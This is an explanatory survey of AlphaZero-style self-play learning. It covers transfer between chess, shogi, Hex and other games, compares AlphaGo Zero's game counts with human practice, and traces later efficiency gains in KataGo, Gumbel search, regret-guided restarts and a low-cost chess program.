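The chess input shows where each type of piece stands in the last eight positions. Further grids record facts the board doesn't show, such as whether a player may still castle and how many moves have passed without progress. To express a chess move, the network picks a starting square and one of 73 moves from it, which gives 4,672 options across the 64 squares. Of the 73, 56 are straight-line moves of up to seven squares in eight directions, and 8 are knight's moves. The other 9 are for a pawn that reaches the last row and becomes something other than a queen. Shogi has more options because players can return captured pieces to the board.

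The *Science* paper names the random noise at the root of the search and the learning rate schedule as the two exceptions to the common settings. The schedule determines how quickly the adjustments to the network's weights shrink during training.

The encodings contain no advice on play, and software can produce them automatically. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) used Ludii, a system with over 500 games written in a common description language. Ludii builds a network's inputs and outputs from a game's description. Someone still has to write down the rules, but no engineer has to design an encoding for each game.

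Chess and shogi are also a fair test of whether the network depends on features specific to Go, because they lack several that suit convolution. In chess, a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting row, so the rules depend on where a piece stands. A queen can cross the whole board in one move, far beyond the reach of a small filter. Both chess and shogi can also end in draws.

### How AlphaZero performed

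In the *Science* version, training the three separate networks took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, on thousands of TPUs.

In Go, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Silver and colleagues conclude that a general approach can match one that used symmetry to produce eight times as much data. This is true, but more training made up for at least some of the missing data. In the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero had beaten the same opponent by 60 games to 40 after training on 21 million games, whereas AlphaGo Zero had played 4.9 million. Each of AlphaZero's training steps also used twice as many positions. The result shows that a program can reach this level without built-in knowledge of symmetry, but not how much slower the learning becomes. DeepMind also changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't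 isolate the effect of any one change. AlphaZero didn't play the stronger version of AlphaGo Zero from the 40-day run.

The chess result attracted more attention and criticism. In the first match, which DeepMind reported in December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. The Register's *Checkmate* collected the objections, many of them from José Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master. AlphaZero ran on specialised chips, while Stockfish ran on an ordinary computer with one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. Stockfish was also not the latest version. Both programs had to move within one minute, but Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, noted that his team had put a lot of work into teaching it when to think for longer. DeepMind had also published only ten games, all AlphaZero wins.

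The matches in the *Science* paper addressed most of these objections. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move and could divide that time among its moves. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess world championship. Of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It also won all of DeepMind's further matches, which were played against the newest development version of Stockfish, against a version with a strong opening book, and from set opening positions.

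The hardware objection is harder to settle, because Stockfish can't use TPUs and AlphaZero's network would run slowly without them. But AlphaZero beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, which suggests that its advantage didn't depend on a small difference in speed. The margin was still modest, as AlphaZero scored about 57% with the 839 draws counted as half a point each, equivalent to a lead of roughly 50 Elo. A narrow win is enough for the question of customisation, because AlphaZero used settings tuned for Go to match a program built on decades of work on chess.

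In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. It still won 46% when it had a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time.

### The same loop, found independently

AlphaZero came from the same team as AlphaGo Zero and inherited much of its design. Expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber developed at University College London, is better evidence that the loop doesn't depend on DeepMind's particular choices. They published the first version of their paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before it appeared, so neither group was copying the other.

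Expert iteration uses the same training loop as AlphaGo Zero, but the tree search is called the expert and the neural network the apprentice. One difference is that the apprentice plays without search to produce the positions the expert then searches from.

The group tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect opposite sides of the board. On a 9 by 9 board, their program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. It still won 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many. MoHex 1.0 was the latest version they could obtain, and a newer one was about 250 Elo stronger on a larger board, so they described their program as competitive with the best rather than better.

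They also tested whether search was necessary during training. They compared expert iteration with a version of the simpler method from the first AlphaGo, which learns from wins and losses without searching, starting both from the same network. Expert iteration learned faster and reached stronger play. In a smaller experiment, they tested another feature shared with AlphaGo Zero, training the network on the search's full distribution of visits. This network was about 50 Elo stronger than one trained only on the move the search chose, although both predicted that move about equally well.

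Expert iteration differed from AlphaGo Zero in many details. It had no gate for new networks and no noise at the root, it kept rollouts, and its network had a simpler design. The group estimated that it trained with about 100,000 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero. These details of DeepMind's set-up are evidently not essential to the loop, at least on a small Hex board.

The Hex program was in one respect more customised than AlphaGo Zero. Its input marks which stones are already connected to each edge, and a player wins by connecting the edges. Its filters are hexagonal, to match the cells of the board. Anthony and colleagues write that the program had no game-specific knowledge beyond the rules. This is true in that a computer can derive the connections from the rules, but someone had to choose to show them to the network.

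### Whether a trained network can change games

One of Marcus's complaints still applies. A person who knows Go can play on a smaller board, or try to lose on purpose, without relearning the game. AlphaGo Zero's network can't accept a board of another size because its last layers have a fixed number of connections.

The restriction to one board size was fairly easy to remove. Soemers and colleagues used networks that are convolutional all the way to the move probabilities and that summarise the whole board before estimating the value, so the same weights work on a board of any size. In most of the games they tested, this design was among the strongest even without transfer learning.

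They then trained networks for 20 hours each on variants of nine games. Without further training, each network played the other variants of its game against networks trained on those variants from the start. Networks that moved from a small board to a larger one often won more than half their games, and sometimes all of them. One likely reason is that games on small boards are shorter and quicker to compute, so a network gets more training in the same 20 hours. Networks that moved to a smaller board usually won less than half their games, but often won some.

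Transfer worked much less well when the rules changed. Transferred networks rarely won more than a few games when the board had a different shape or the winning condition changed, as in misère Hex, where connecting the edges loses. When networks were transferred between different games, most win rates were close to zero. The main exception was a network trained on minishogi, a small version of shogi, which won 97% of its games at full shogi. Its opponent had spent its 20 hours of training on the much larger game, so the result is better evidence about how to use limited training time than about mastery of shogi.

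A further 20 hours of training on the new game helped in many cases, and transferred networks often ended up stronger than networks trained from scratch. But the earlier training sometimes did lasting harm. Networks first trained on a version of Hex with diagonal connections often remained far weaker than networks trained only on ordinary Hex.

Other network designs are more flexible. *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024) cites work by Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv, who used a graph network to play Othello on boards from 5 to 16 squares wide. A graph network treats the board as a set of linked points. The agents in *AlphaViT* can train on several games at once with a single set of weights. So one network can learn several games through self-play, but it needs training on each game it plays. None of these systems has been shown to read the rules of an unfamiliar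 game and play it sensibly straight away, as humans can.

### A game without a tradition

Chess, shogi and Go are well studied, and engineers know from long experience how to represent them on a computer. WallGo, which became known through a Korean television series in 2025, is a better test of what happens without that experience. On a 7 by 7 board, a player moves a stone up to two steps and then builds a wall beside it, and the player who encloses more territory wins. In *WallZero*, Chen, Arjonilla and colleagues (2026) trained an AlphaZero program for the two-player game on four consumer graphics cards. The program won all eight games it played against two professional Go players, one of them of the highest rank. There were no WallGo masters to test it against, and the professionals had played only a few practice games, so the result isn't comparable to beating Lee Sedol at Go.

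The team also measured how much input design matters. They trained four versions for about 456 GPU-hours each and had them play one another.

| Input | Average win rate against the other three |
|---|---|
| Stones, walls and whose turn it is | 11% |
| The same, plus enclosed territory | 27% |
| The same, plus squares each player can reach in one turn | 79% |
| The same, plus recent history, with training on symmetric positions | 83% |

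The program could compute all these features from the rules, yet marking the reachable squares turned a weak player into a strong one. Game-specific additions also speed up learning in KataGo, a later Go program. The reachable-squares result is the best evidence for the sceptics' charge, because it shows that a good choice of input can help a great deal when training time is limited. But the networks in that comparison had only one residual block, so they had few layers with which to compute where the stones could go. The network that beat the professionals had ten blocks and received the full set of features, so it isn't clear how well a network of that size would have done without them.

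## What it means to need millions of games

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first training run, and commentators in October 2017 disagreed about whether that was a lot. Pedro Domingos told Axios that it was "vastly more" than Lee Sedol had played to become champion. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) called it "relatively modest", and Quanta Magazine (2017) found it surprising that a program could learn so quickly in a game with so many possibilities. Both reactions are reasonable, since Domingos was comparing the program with a person and the others were comparing the number of games with the number of possibilities in Go. But "millions of games" can refer to several different quantities, and the objection that the program needs too many is stronger for some of them than for others.

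### What there is to count

A game gives the network one result to learn from. A position is a situation where the program must choose a move, while a simulation usually evaluates a position that never appears on the board. Computation is the arithmetic all this requires, and elapsed time is how long it takes by the clock.

Silver and colleagues report the number of games but not their average length. If games averaged 200 moves, the 4.9 million games contained about a billion positions. Training used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or 1.43 billion examples, so it used each position about one and a half times on average. At 1,600 simulations per move, the program would have run about 1.6 trillion simulations. Dean puts a typical game at 150 moves, which would lower the total to 1.2 trillion. The 4.9 million games probably exclude the matches that tested new networks, which would add another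 280,000 games at 400 after every 1,000 training steps.

*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) estimates the computation used for self-play from the thinking time per move. At 0.4 seconds a move, one machine with four TPUs can make 648,000 moves in three days, enough for about 3,000 games. DeepMind would have needed about 1,600 such machines to play 4.9 million games of 211 moves. At the rental prices of March 2018, the chips would have cost about $3 million, or 60 cents a game. The estimate assumes that each machine played one game at a time. If the machines could play several at once without slowing down much, DeepMind needed fewer of them.

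| | Three-day run | 40-day run | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 4.9 million | 29 million | reported |
| Positions | about 1 billion | about 6 billion | 200 moves a game |
| Training examples | 1.43 billion | 6.35 billion | reported batches |
| Simulations | about 1.6 trillion | about 9 trillion | 200 moves a game, 1,600 simulations a move |
| Time on one machine | about 13 years | about 155 years | 211 moves a game; larger network takes twice as long per move |

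Confusing these units can cause large errors. Discover Magazine reported 1,600 simulations per game rather than per move, which understates the search about 200-fold. Scientific American reported that training involved four TPUs, but those were the chips the finished program used to play its matches. DeepMind (2017) wrote that AlphaGo had become "progressively more efficient" and illustrated this with a chart of the rated power of the chips each version played on, which fell from over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to a small fraction of that for AlphaGo Zero. The chart does not include the power used for training.

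### Sample efficiency and compute efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains per unit of experience, such as a game or a position, while compute efficiency is how much it gains per unit of computation. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) treats sample efficiency as a separate measure from final performance and computation, and gives robotics as an important case in which data are scarce.

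To compare learners fairly, one can fix a level of skill and measure what each needs to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for image recognition by counting the arithmetic operations that later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. By 2019 the number had fallen 44-fold. The paper then split each network's gain into two factors, the number of passes through the training images and the arithmetic per pass.

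The two factors can move in opposite directions. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as much arithmetic, so it needed 4.3 times less computation overall. A later network, ShuffleNet, needed only 3.8 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each took so little arithmetic that the network needed 21 times less computation overall. ShuffleNet therefore needed about a fifth of the computation GoogLeNet did, although it went through the images almost three times as often.

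Something similar seems to have happened in Go. Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's performance with an eighth of the computation. Yet AlphaZero had played over four times as many games as the version of AlphaGo Zero that it beat in 2017. The two comparisons may involve different versions of AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaZero's shorter searches reduced the computation needed for each game without teaching the network more per game.

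AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo with far fewer games. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) estimates that the AlphaGo that faced Lee Sedol had trained on 100 million or more games of self-play, because DeepMind retrained it several times against stronger versions of itself. AlphaGo Zero played about a twentieth as many, and did not use the 160,000 human games that AlphaGo had started from. But it needed fewer games partly because it ran a full search before every move, which took more computation per game than the fast games AlphaGo learned from.

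### How many lifetimes of play

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post about AlphaGo Zero imagined a serious player who plays two games a day for 60 years. That makes about 44,000 games, so the three-day run contained about 110 lifetimes of play. Lake and colleagues guess that Lee Sedol had played around 50,000 games, which gives nearly the same ratio.

This comparison is between players of different skill. AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee halfway through its training, after roughly 2.5 million games if it played them at a steady rate. That is about 50 times as many as Lee Sedol had played. The rest of the training took it further beyond human level. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* gives ratings of 3,526 for Lee Sedol and 3,661 for Ke Jie, then the world's top player, against more than 5,000 for AlphaGo Zero.

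The gap between people and AlphaGo Zero is much wider at the beginning of learning. Lake and colleagues point out that after a few games, a person can beat someone who has only just learned the rules. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had probably played about 200,000 games and was still focused on capturing stones, as beginners do.

A player also inherits what others have learned, through books and teachers. The same commenter tried to include this by counting everyone's games. If 120 million people have ever played Go, at 44,000 games each, humanity has played about 5 trillion games, a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero. Few of those people can have played twice a day for life, but even a total a thousand times smaller would far exceed AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million. But each player inherits only the lessons that survive in books and teaching. A human champion therefore draws on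 the equivalent of more than 44,000 games, but nobody knows how many more.

The number of games played is also a poor measure of human practice. Another commenter, ChristianKl, replied that strong players spend much of their time solving Go problems and discussing past games. He recalled reading that some professionals had solved every published problem. Zvi agreed that in board and card games generally, once a player has a basic grasp, analysis and deliberate practice matter far more than the number of games.

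Much of that practice is mental search, so it is fairer to compare imagined positions than games. If a player examines 100 positions before each of 100 moves in all 44,000 games, which is a generous estimate, the total is 440 million positions. AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 trillion simulations are more than 3,000 times as many. Even if study away from the board multiplied the player's total by ten, the program would have examined hundreds of times as many. Including mental search therefore makes the gap larger, and AlphaGo Zero learns faster than people only in elapsed time.

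People also bring general skills to a new game. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on why neural networks need so much data, argues that sample efficiency is poorly defined until one states what the learner already knows. It describes an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the cues people rely on in a simple platform video game, for example by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks. When the main cues were masked together, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under two. Removing most of these cues hardly affected a learning program on a smaller version of the game, because it had never used them. Go offers fewer everyday cues than a video game, but an adult beginner can already recognise a surrounded group and understand an explanation, while AlphaGo Zero's network starts with neither ability.

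### Whether AlphaGo Zero learns in an inferior way

Critics point out that AlphaGo Zero needs millions of games, while people need far fewer. Both claims are broadly true, though "needs" is a little too strong. DeepMind reported how many games the program used, not the smallest number that would have been enough, and later programs have managed with far fewer. Critics draw two separate conclusions, that AlphaGo Zero learns in an inferior way and that its method can't work where experience is hard to get.

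Lake and colleagues make the best case that such programs learn in an inferior way. Their paper, written before AlphaGo Zero, discusses AlphaGo and DQN, DeepMind's early Atari-playing system. In the Atari game Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN trained on the equivalent of 924 hours of play and reached less than 10% of the score of a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. Later versions came close to the tester's score but still needed hundreds of hours. Two of the paper's authors watched about two minutes of expert play and reached comparable scores after at most 20 minutes of practice.

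They anticipated and accepted the objection that people have a head start. In their view, people learn quickly because they never start from scratch, so a machine meant to learn like a person must also be able to bring knowledge to a new task. On this view, a blank start is one of the program's flaws and doesn't excuse its slowness.

Lake and colleagues also argued, as Marcus later did, that AlphaGo was less flexible than a human player. A skilled Go player can adapt at once to a board with holes in it or a rule that the first capture wins, but Lake and colleagues expected AlphaGo to need reprogramming and retraining for many such changes.

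AlphaGo Zero's search takes the rules from outside the network, so with new rules it could immediately find the legal moves and score finished games correctly. But the search also depends on the network's move probabilities and values, which would still be those learned from the old game. In experiments by Soemers and colleagues, such probabilities and values rarely transferred well to new rules.

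Ladders are a smaller example of the same weakness. AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn them, which The Economist attributes to an inability to extrapolate. A person who has seen the first few steps of a ladder can usually tell that the pattern will continue across the board.

The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* compares reinforcement learning to a beginner who knows the legal moves but not how the game is scored, and who loses thousands of games before working out how to win. The comparison doesn't fit AlphaGo Zero in one respect, because the program has the scoring rules and uses them in its search. But the article is right that a human beginner can ask for advice, while AlphaGo Zero has no way to use a one-sentence explanation of how a ladder works.

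*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the difference in sample efficiency comes from comparing experienced people with untrained networks. It adds that larger networks generally need fewer examples, and that the brain has around 150 trillion synapses (connections between cells). If the essay is right, people may need fewer games because they have more knowledge and brains larger than the networks, rather than because they learn in a better way.

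Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher whose views the essay discusses, agreed in its comments that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with a self-driving car's training data. But he argued that no existing general algorithm could spend 18 years gathering varied experience and then learn to drive in 30 hours, so a gap remains even with equal data. He also thought that AlphaZero's tens of millions of games would remain an important fact about it even if nearly all of them could have taken place "in its head".

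The comparison with Go players shows that AlphaGo Zero learns much less from each game than an experienced person does. It can't settle this dispute, because the players differ from AlphaGo Zero in background, brain size and learning mechanism all at once.

Defenders of the method can accept that AlphaGo Zero has low sample efficiency but argue that this doesn't matter because simulated games are cheap. The games cost about $3 million in total, or 60 cents each. If games are plentiful, a learner that uses 50 times as many and reaches champion strength in a day and a half is not inferior for the purpose of playing Go. But cheap games don't answer Lake and colleagues' point about flexibility, because even if retraining the program for a new version of Go is affordable, a person can often play that version without retraining.

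### Where experience is costly

The fact that games are easy to simulate is a much weaker reply to the claim that the method can't work where experience is hard to get. The method works when simulation is easy, but the criticism still applies where it isn't.

Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, set out this criticism in detail in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). He cites Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, which needed 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, before its median score across 57 Atari games matched human performance. The previous record was 70 million frames, but most people pick up an Atari game within minutes. Simulated robots took between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn simple movements.

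Training can also fail by chance. When Irpan trained a program to balance a simulated pendulum, one of the simplest control tasks, three of ten runs failed, even though they differed only in their random starting point. Researchers therefore have to run each setting they test more than once, which multiplies the experience they need. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games don't include the preliminary run that DeepMind used to tune the search.

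Irpan himself raised the counterargument that sample efficiency hardly matters where experience is easy to generate. He listed Go, chess and Atari among the tasks with almost unlimited experience, but thought that most real-world tasks were different. Despite his criticism, he admired AlphaGo as an unambiguous win for deep reinforcement learning.

If a robot takes one minute to attempt a task, matching AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would take more than nine years of continuous work, though several robots could share it. Without a simulator, the search would be a bigger problem than the number of games. AlphaGo Zero ran 1.6 trillion simulations, which it could do quickly only because a computer can work out the result of every move from the rules of Go. A robot that couldn't predict the results of its actions would have to try each one physically. At one second a trial, the same amount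 of search would take about 50,000 years.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes work even when experience is hard to gather. One of Irpan's examples is a system that learned to design neural networks from 12,800 trials, each of which meant training a whole network. He explains that so few trials were enough because the reward was informative. The system could learn from a rise in accuracy as small as 70% to 71%, whereas a game of Go gives only a win or a loss. That system did not use AlphaGo Zero's method, but it shows that the number of trials needed depends on the task as well as on the learner.

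Engineers can also make experience easier to get by simulating it. Domingos questioned how far AlphaGo Zero's approach would carry over from a game with defined rules to something like a busy street with unpredictable pedestrians. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Waymo's self-driving cars have since covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Waymo also trains its driving system on billions of simulated miles. Although this isn't a success for AlphaGo Zero's method, it shows that people can build useful simulators even for a task without exact rules, though Waymo also had a very large amount of real driving to draw on.

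Learning has also come to require less experience since 2018, so Irpan's figures describe only the methods of his time. Two years after his essay, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that sample-efficient methods now existed. A later descendant of AlphaGo Zero learned to play many Atari games well from about two hours of play.

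## How far the number of games and the cost have come down

Training a strong board-game program from random play takes far less computation than it did in 2017, but it still takes millions of games. The number of games is hard to reduce because each game gives the network only one result to learn from. The search provides a policy target at every move, so AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced about a billion policy targets but only 4.9 million results. A game's result is also a noisy measure of how good any one position was. If a player who is winning blunders near the end and loses, the training data records every earlier position as a loss for that player.

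*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes a trade-off in the length of searches. Short searches let a program finish more games with the same computation, which helps it learn values. But after a short search, the visit counts usually stay close to the network's original probabilities, so the policy has little to learn from them. Informal tests by another programmer suggested that in Go the policy learns best from searches not much shorter than AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move. A program can learn values from much shorter searches, since the first AlphaGo trained a decent value network on games that its policy played without any search.

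David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, wrote the open-source Go program KataGo. It keeps AlphaGo Zero's training loop, starting from random play and using no human games, but changes many details to learn faster.

### How KataGo learns faster

KataGo eases the conflict over search length with playout cap randomisation ("playout" is Wu's word for a simulation). It runs a full search of 600 simulations on a random quarter of turns and a fast search of 100 on the rest. It records only the full searches for training and uses the fast ones to finish the game sooner. The average is 225 simulations per move, so KataGo can finish about 2.7 times as many games as it could with 600 on every move. After the first two days of training, Wu raised the limits to 1,000 and 200.

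Policy target pruning lets KataGo explore more widely without teaching the network to play the bad moves it tries. KataGo adds noise at the root as AlphaGo Zero does, but the search can still abandon a good move because its first evaluation is poor. KataGo therefore gives every root move that it has tried a minimum of √(2Pn) simulations, where P is the move's probability after the noise and n is the number of simulations so far. With 600 simulations, a move with a probability of 5% gets at least eight. Most of these moves are bad, so before training, KataGo removes the forced simulations that PUCT wouldn't have made by itself.

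Global pooling gives the network information about the whole board, which small convolutional filters don't provide directly. In several layers, KataGo takes the average and the maximum of certain features over the entire board and feeds them back to every point. This information matters in ko fights, where a player who may not immediately retake a stone first makes a threat elsewhere. Wu expects global pooling to help in other games too, because strong players tend to choose simple moves when ahead and complicated ones when behind.

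KataGo's network also learns to predict the opponent's next move. The program never uses this prediction to play, but the extra target lets the network learn more from each position.

The remaining changes draw on knowledge of Go. KataGo's network predicts the final score and which player will own each point at the end, as well as the winner. If a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, the final ownership of that corner shows where the mistake was, which the result alone does not. KataGo also gives its network information that AlphaGo Zero's network had to learn to compute, such as how many liberties a group has, whether a ladder would capture it, and which areas are safe whatever the opponent plays.

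### Which of the gains are general

To measure what each technique contributes, Wu removed one at a time from KataGo and trained each resulting version for about two days. He compared their strength with the complete program's after the same amount of self-play computation.

| Technique removed | Elo lost | Training needed for equal strength, relative to the complete program |
|---|---|---|
| Playout cap randomisation | 87 | 1.37 times |
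| Forced simulations and policy target pruning | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and end-of-game shortcuts | 161 | 1.55 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make KataGo about nine times as fast. The four techniques that aren't specific to Go account for a factor of 3.6, and the two that are account for a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the factors assumes that the techniques work independently, which the experiment did not test. Wu thinks nine is too low, because the benefit of several techniques was still growing when the two-day runs ended.

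How the gains divide between general and Go-specific depends on how one classifies the ownership target. Other games may have nothing like ownership, but Wu generalizes from it that when a result is made up of smaller events, a network will probably learn faster by predicting those events as well. If that idea counts as general, only the factor of 1.55 in the last row of the table comes purely from knowledge of Go.

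Wu concludes that although AlphaZero succeeded without game-specific inputs, it is "far from obsoleting them". The WallGo experiment with different inputs supports this conclusion.

### Fifty times less computation

KataGo's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors (GPUs), or about 1.4 GPU-years. Wu compares this with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which trained on 2,000 GPUs of the same model for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo was strong enough to beat professional players, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, with both programs using 1,600 simulations per move. KataGo was therefore somewhat stronger, with about a fiftieth of the training computation.

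The techniques in the table account for a factor of about nine. Wu attributes some of the rest to engineering. Some probably also comes from starting with a small network and replacing it with larger ones during training. By Wu's rule of thumb, an evaluation by the first network takes about a twenty-fourth as much computation as one by the last.

KataGo played 4.2 million games, a fifth of the 21 million that AlphaZero played in 2017 but nearly as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. Wu rates KataGo as a strong professional after 1.0 million games and as superhuman after 2.5 million, roughly the number AlphaGo Zero had played when it overtook AlphaGo Lee. Comparing total games slightly understates KataGo's reduction from AlphaGo Zero, because more than half of KataGo's games were on smaller boards. The reduction is larger in positions: KataGo recorded 241 million for training,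 about a quarter of AlphaGo Zero's billion, and used each about four times. But none of these reductions is close to fifty-fold. KataGo mostly used less computation per game, averaging 225 to 400 simulations per move where ELF OpenGo ran 1,600.

Comparisons with DeepMind's computation are less exact, because published figures for AlphaZero's Go training differ by a factor of four. Wu gives about 41 TPU-years. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours, or 171 TPU-years. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's games, so Wu's figure implies a run of three days and the larger figure implies twelve and a half. The *Science* version of the AlphaZero paper reports 13 days for Go, which supports the larger figure. Wu doesn't explain the shorter duration. Neither figure can be compared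 exactly with KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years, because the chips are different, so ELF OpenGo is the better comparison.

### One network for many boards

Training on smaller boards also lets a single KataGo network play on any square board from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19. The network receives the komi and the rules on ko and suicide as inputs, and Wu varied all of these at random during training. He also included handicap games, in which Black gets free moves at the start. Most earlier programs of this kind could play on only one board size and under one set of rules.

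KataGo therefore partly answers Marcus's complaint that AlphaGo Zero can't cope with small changes to the game. But it trained on all the variations it can play, so it doesn't show that a network can adapt to a rule it wasn't trained on. Training on these variations also didn't make KataGo invulnerable, since programs trained specifically to beat it have succeeded.

### Shorter searches

KataGo needs some long searches because it trains its policy on visit counts, which carry little information after a short search. Gumbel AlphaZero, based on the work of Danihelka and colleagues, avoids this problem by changing both the search and the training target. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes the procedure. At the root, the program draws a few different candidate moves at random, favouring those that the network thinks likely. It divides the simulations among them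 in rounds, drops the weaker candidates after each round, and plays the one that remains. With 16 simulations and four candidates, for example, each candidate might get two simulations, after which the best two get four more each.

Gumbel AlphaZero computes the policy's training target using the values that the search found for the moves it tried and the value network's estimate for the rest. The search also differs from AlphaGo Zero's below the root, where, according to *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026), it chooses branches with an improved policy that combines the network's probabilities with the values found so far.

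Danihelka and colleagues illustrate the benefit of drawing candidates at random with a three-move example in which searching only the two most likely moves always misses the good one. If the program instead draws two candidates according to the network's probabilities, the good move is among them about 49% of the time. Playing the better candidate therefore scores 0.49 on average, compared with 0.2 without search.

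The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Gumbel search comes with a proof that it improves the policy, which is unusual for a method of this kind. *MiniZero* (2023) found that Gumbel programs can perform comparably with only a few simulations, but that more simulations still help, especially when a game requires looking far ahead. It therefore proposes a schedule that begins with two simulations per move and reaches 200 in the last ten of 300 training iterations, with an average of 16. Like KataGo's fast searches, this schedule reduces the computation per game but not the number of game results needed to train the network.

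### Starting games from past mistakes

Another way to reduce the amount of play needed for training is to choose more carefully where games begin. AlphaGo Zero starts every game from the empty board, so a well-trained program spends much of its time on positions it already plays well. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* proposes Go-Exploit, which starts many games from positions that came up in earlier games or searches. It picks these positions at random, regardless of whether the program can still learn from them.

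Tsai and colleagues start half of the training games from a small store of positions that the program has misjudged. They choose positions with high regret, which they define as the average of (V − z)² from a position to the end of the game, where V is the search's value for the move it chose and z is the final result. If the search rates its moves at +0.5 throughout and the player loses, the regret is (0.5 + 1)², or 2.25. Most positions have a regret near zero, which makes exact values hard to predict, so an extra part of the network learns to rank positions by regret instead. This also lets the program select positions that the search considered but that never arose in a game.

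The team tested the method on 9 by 9 Go, 10 by 10 Othello and 11 by 11 Hex, giving every program the same number of training positions. Regret-guided restarts produced programs that were on average 77 Elo stronger than ordinary AlphaZero, enough to win about 61% of games against it. They were also 89 Elo stronger than Go-Exploit, whose early lead over AlphaZero had disappeared by the end of training in some of the games. The team also continued training a 9 by 9 Go network that had almost stopped improving. Its win rate against a KataGo network of the same size rose from 69.3% to 78.2% with regret-guided restarts, compared with 70.2% with ordinary training.

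This is a gain in sample efficiency because the number of positions was fixed, but it is much smaller than KataGo's gain in computation. Each training iteration also took about 25% longer with the small network in the main experiment, though only about 3% longer with the larger one. Nobody has yet shown the same gain on a full-sized Go board.

### A chess program for $43

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style chess program from random weights in two and a half days on a machine with eight consumer graphics cards. Renting the machine for the final run cost $43.20, not counting the experiments that led up to it.

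| Program | Game | Self-play games | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | Go | 4.9 million | about 53 TPU-years (estimate) |
| KataGo | Go | 4.2 million | 1.4 GPU-years |
| Braun's program | Chess | 3.25 million | 0.05 GPU-years |

The estimate for AlphaGo Zero assumes 1,600 machines with four TPUs each. The three programs used different chips, and a chess game takes less computation than a game of Go, so the last column shows the trend only roughly. Even so, computation has clearly fallen by a very large factor, while the number of games has fallen by about a third.

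Braun's program is also weaker than the other two relative to the best players of its game. It reached a rating of 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move, which Braun estimates take under five seconds. That rating comes from matches against Stockfish 13, which was limited to searching at most 200,000 positions per move. The older Stockfish that first played AlphaZero searched 70 million positions per second, so it would have reached that limit in about three milliseconds. Braun puts his program about 400 Elo below the top of his rating scale, and further training improved it little. The result shows that the method can produce a very strong chess player cheaply, but not that $43 is enough to reproduce AlphaZero.

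Braun's experiments also test how well techniques from Go carry over. He considered tuning his settings on 7 by 7 and 9 by 9 Go, where experiments take less computation than in chess. In his trial games, the first player had a strong advantage, the games were short, and the network quickly learned to judge positions, so he doubted that settings that worked for small-board Go would suit chess. AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish with search settings tuned on full-sized Go, so the method can work without ideal settings, although inefficient ones matter more on a small budget.

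Playout cap randomisation is a more direct test, since Wu classed it as a general technique. Braun tried 600 simulations on a quarter of moves and 150 on the rest. The short searches took 43% of the search computation but produced no policy targets. In Go, the extra games make up for this. Chess games are shorter and their outcomes often clearer, and Braun's network was already learning values well, so extra game results were less needed. He went back to searching every move to the same limit. He doesn't report how much playing strength this gained, so his experience only suggests that a technique that makes no reference to Go can still owe much of its benefit to the length of Go games.

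Braun's program kept other ideas from KataGo, including global pooling, the early use of a smaller network, and extra prediction targets. He didn't measure how much strength each one added.

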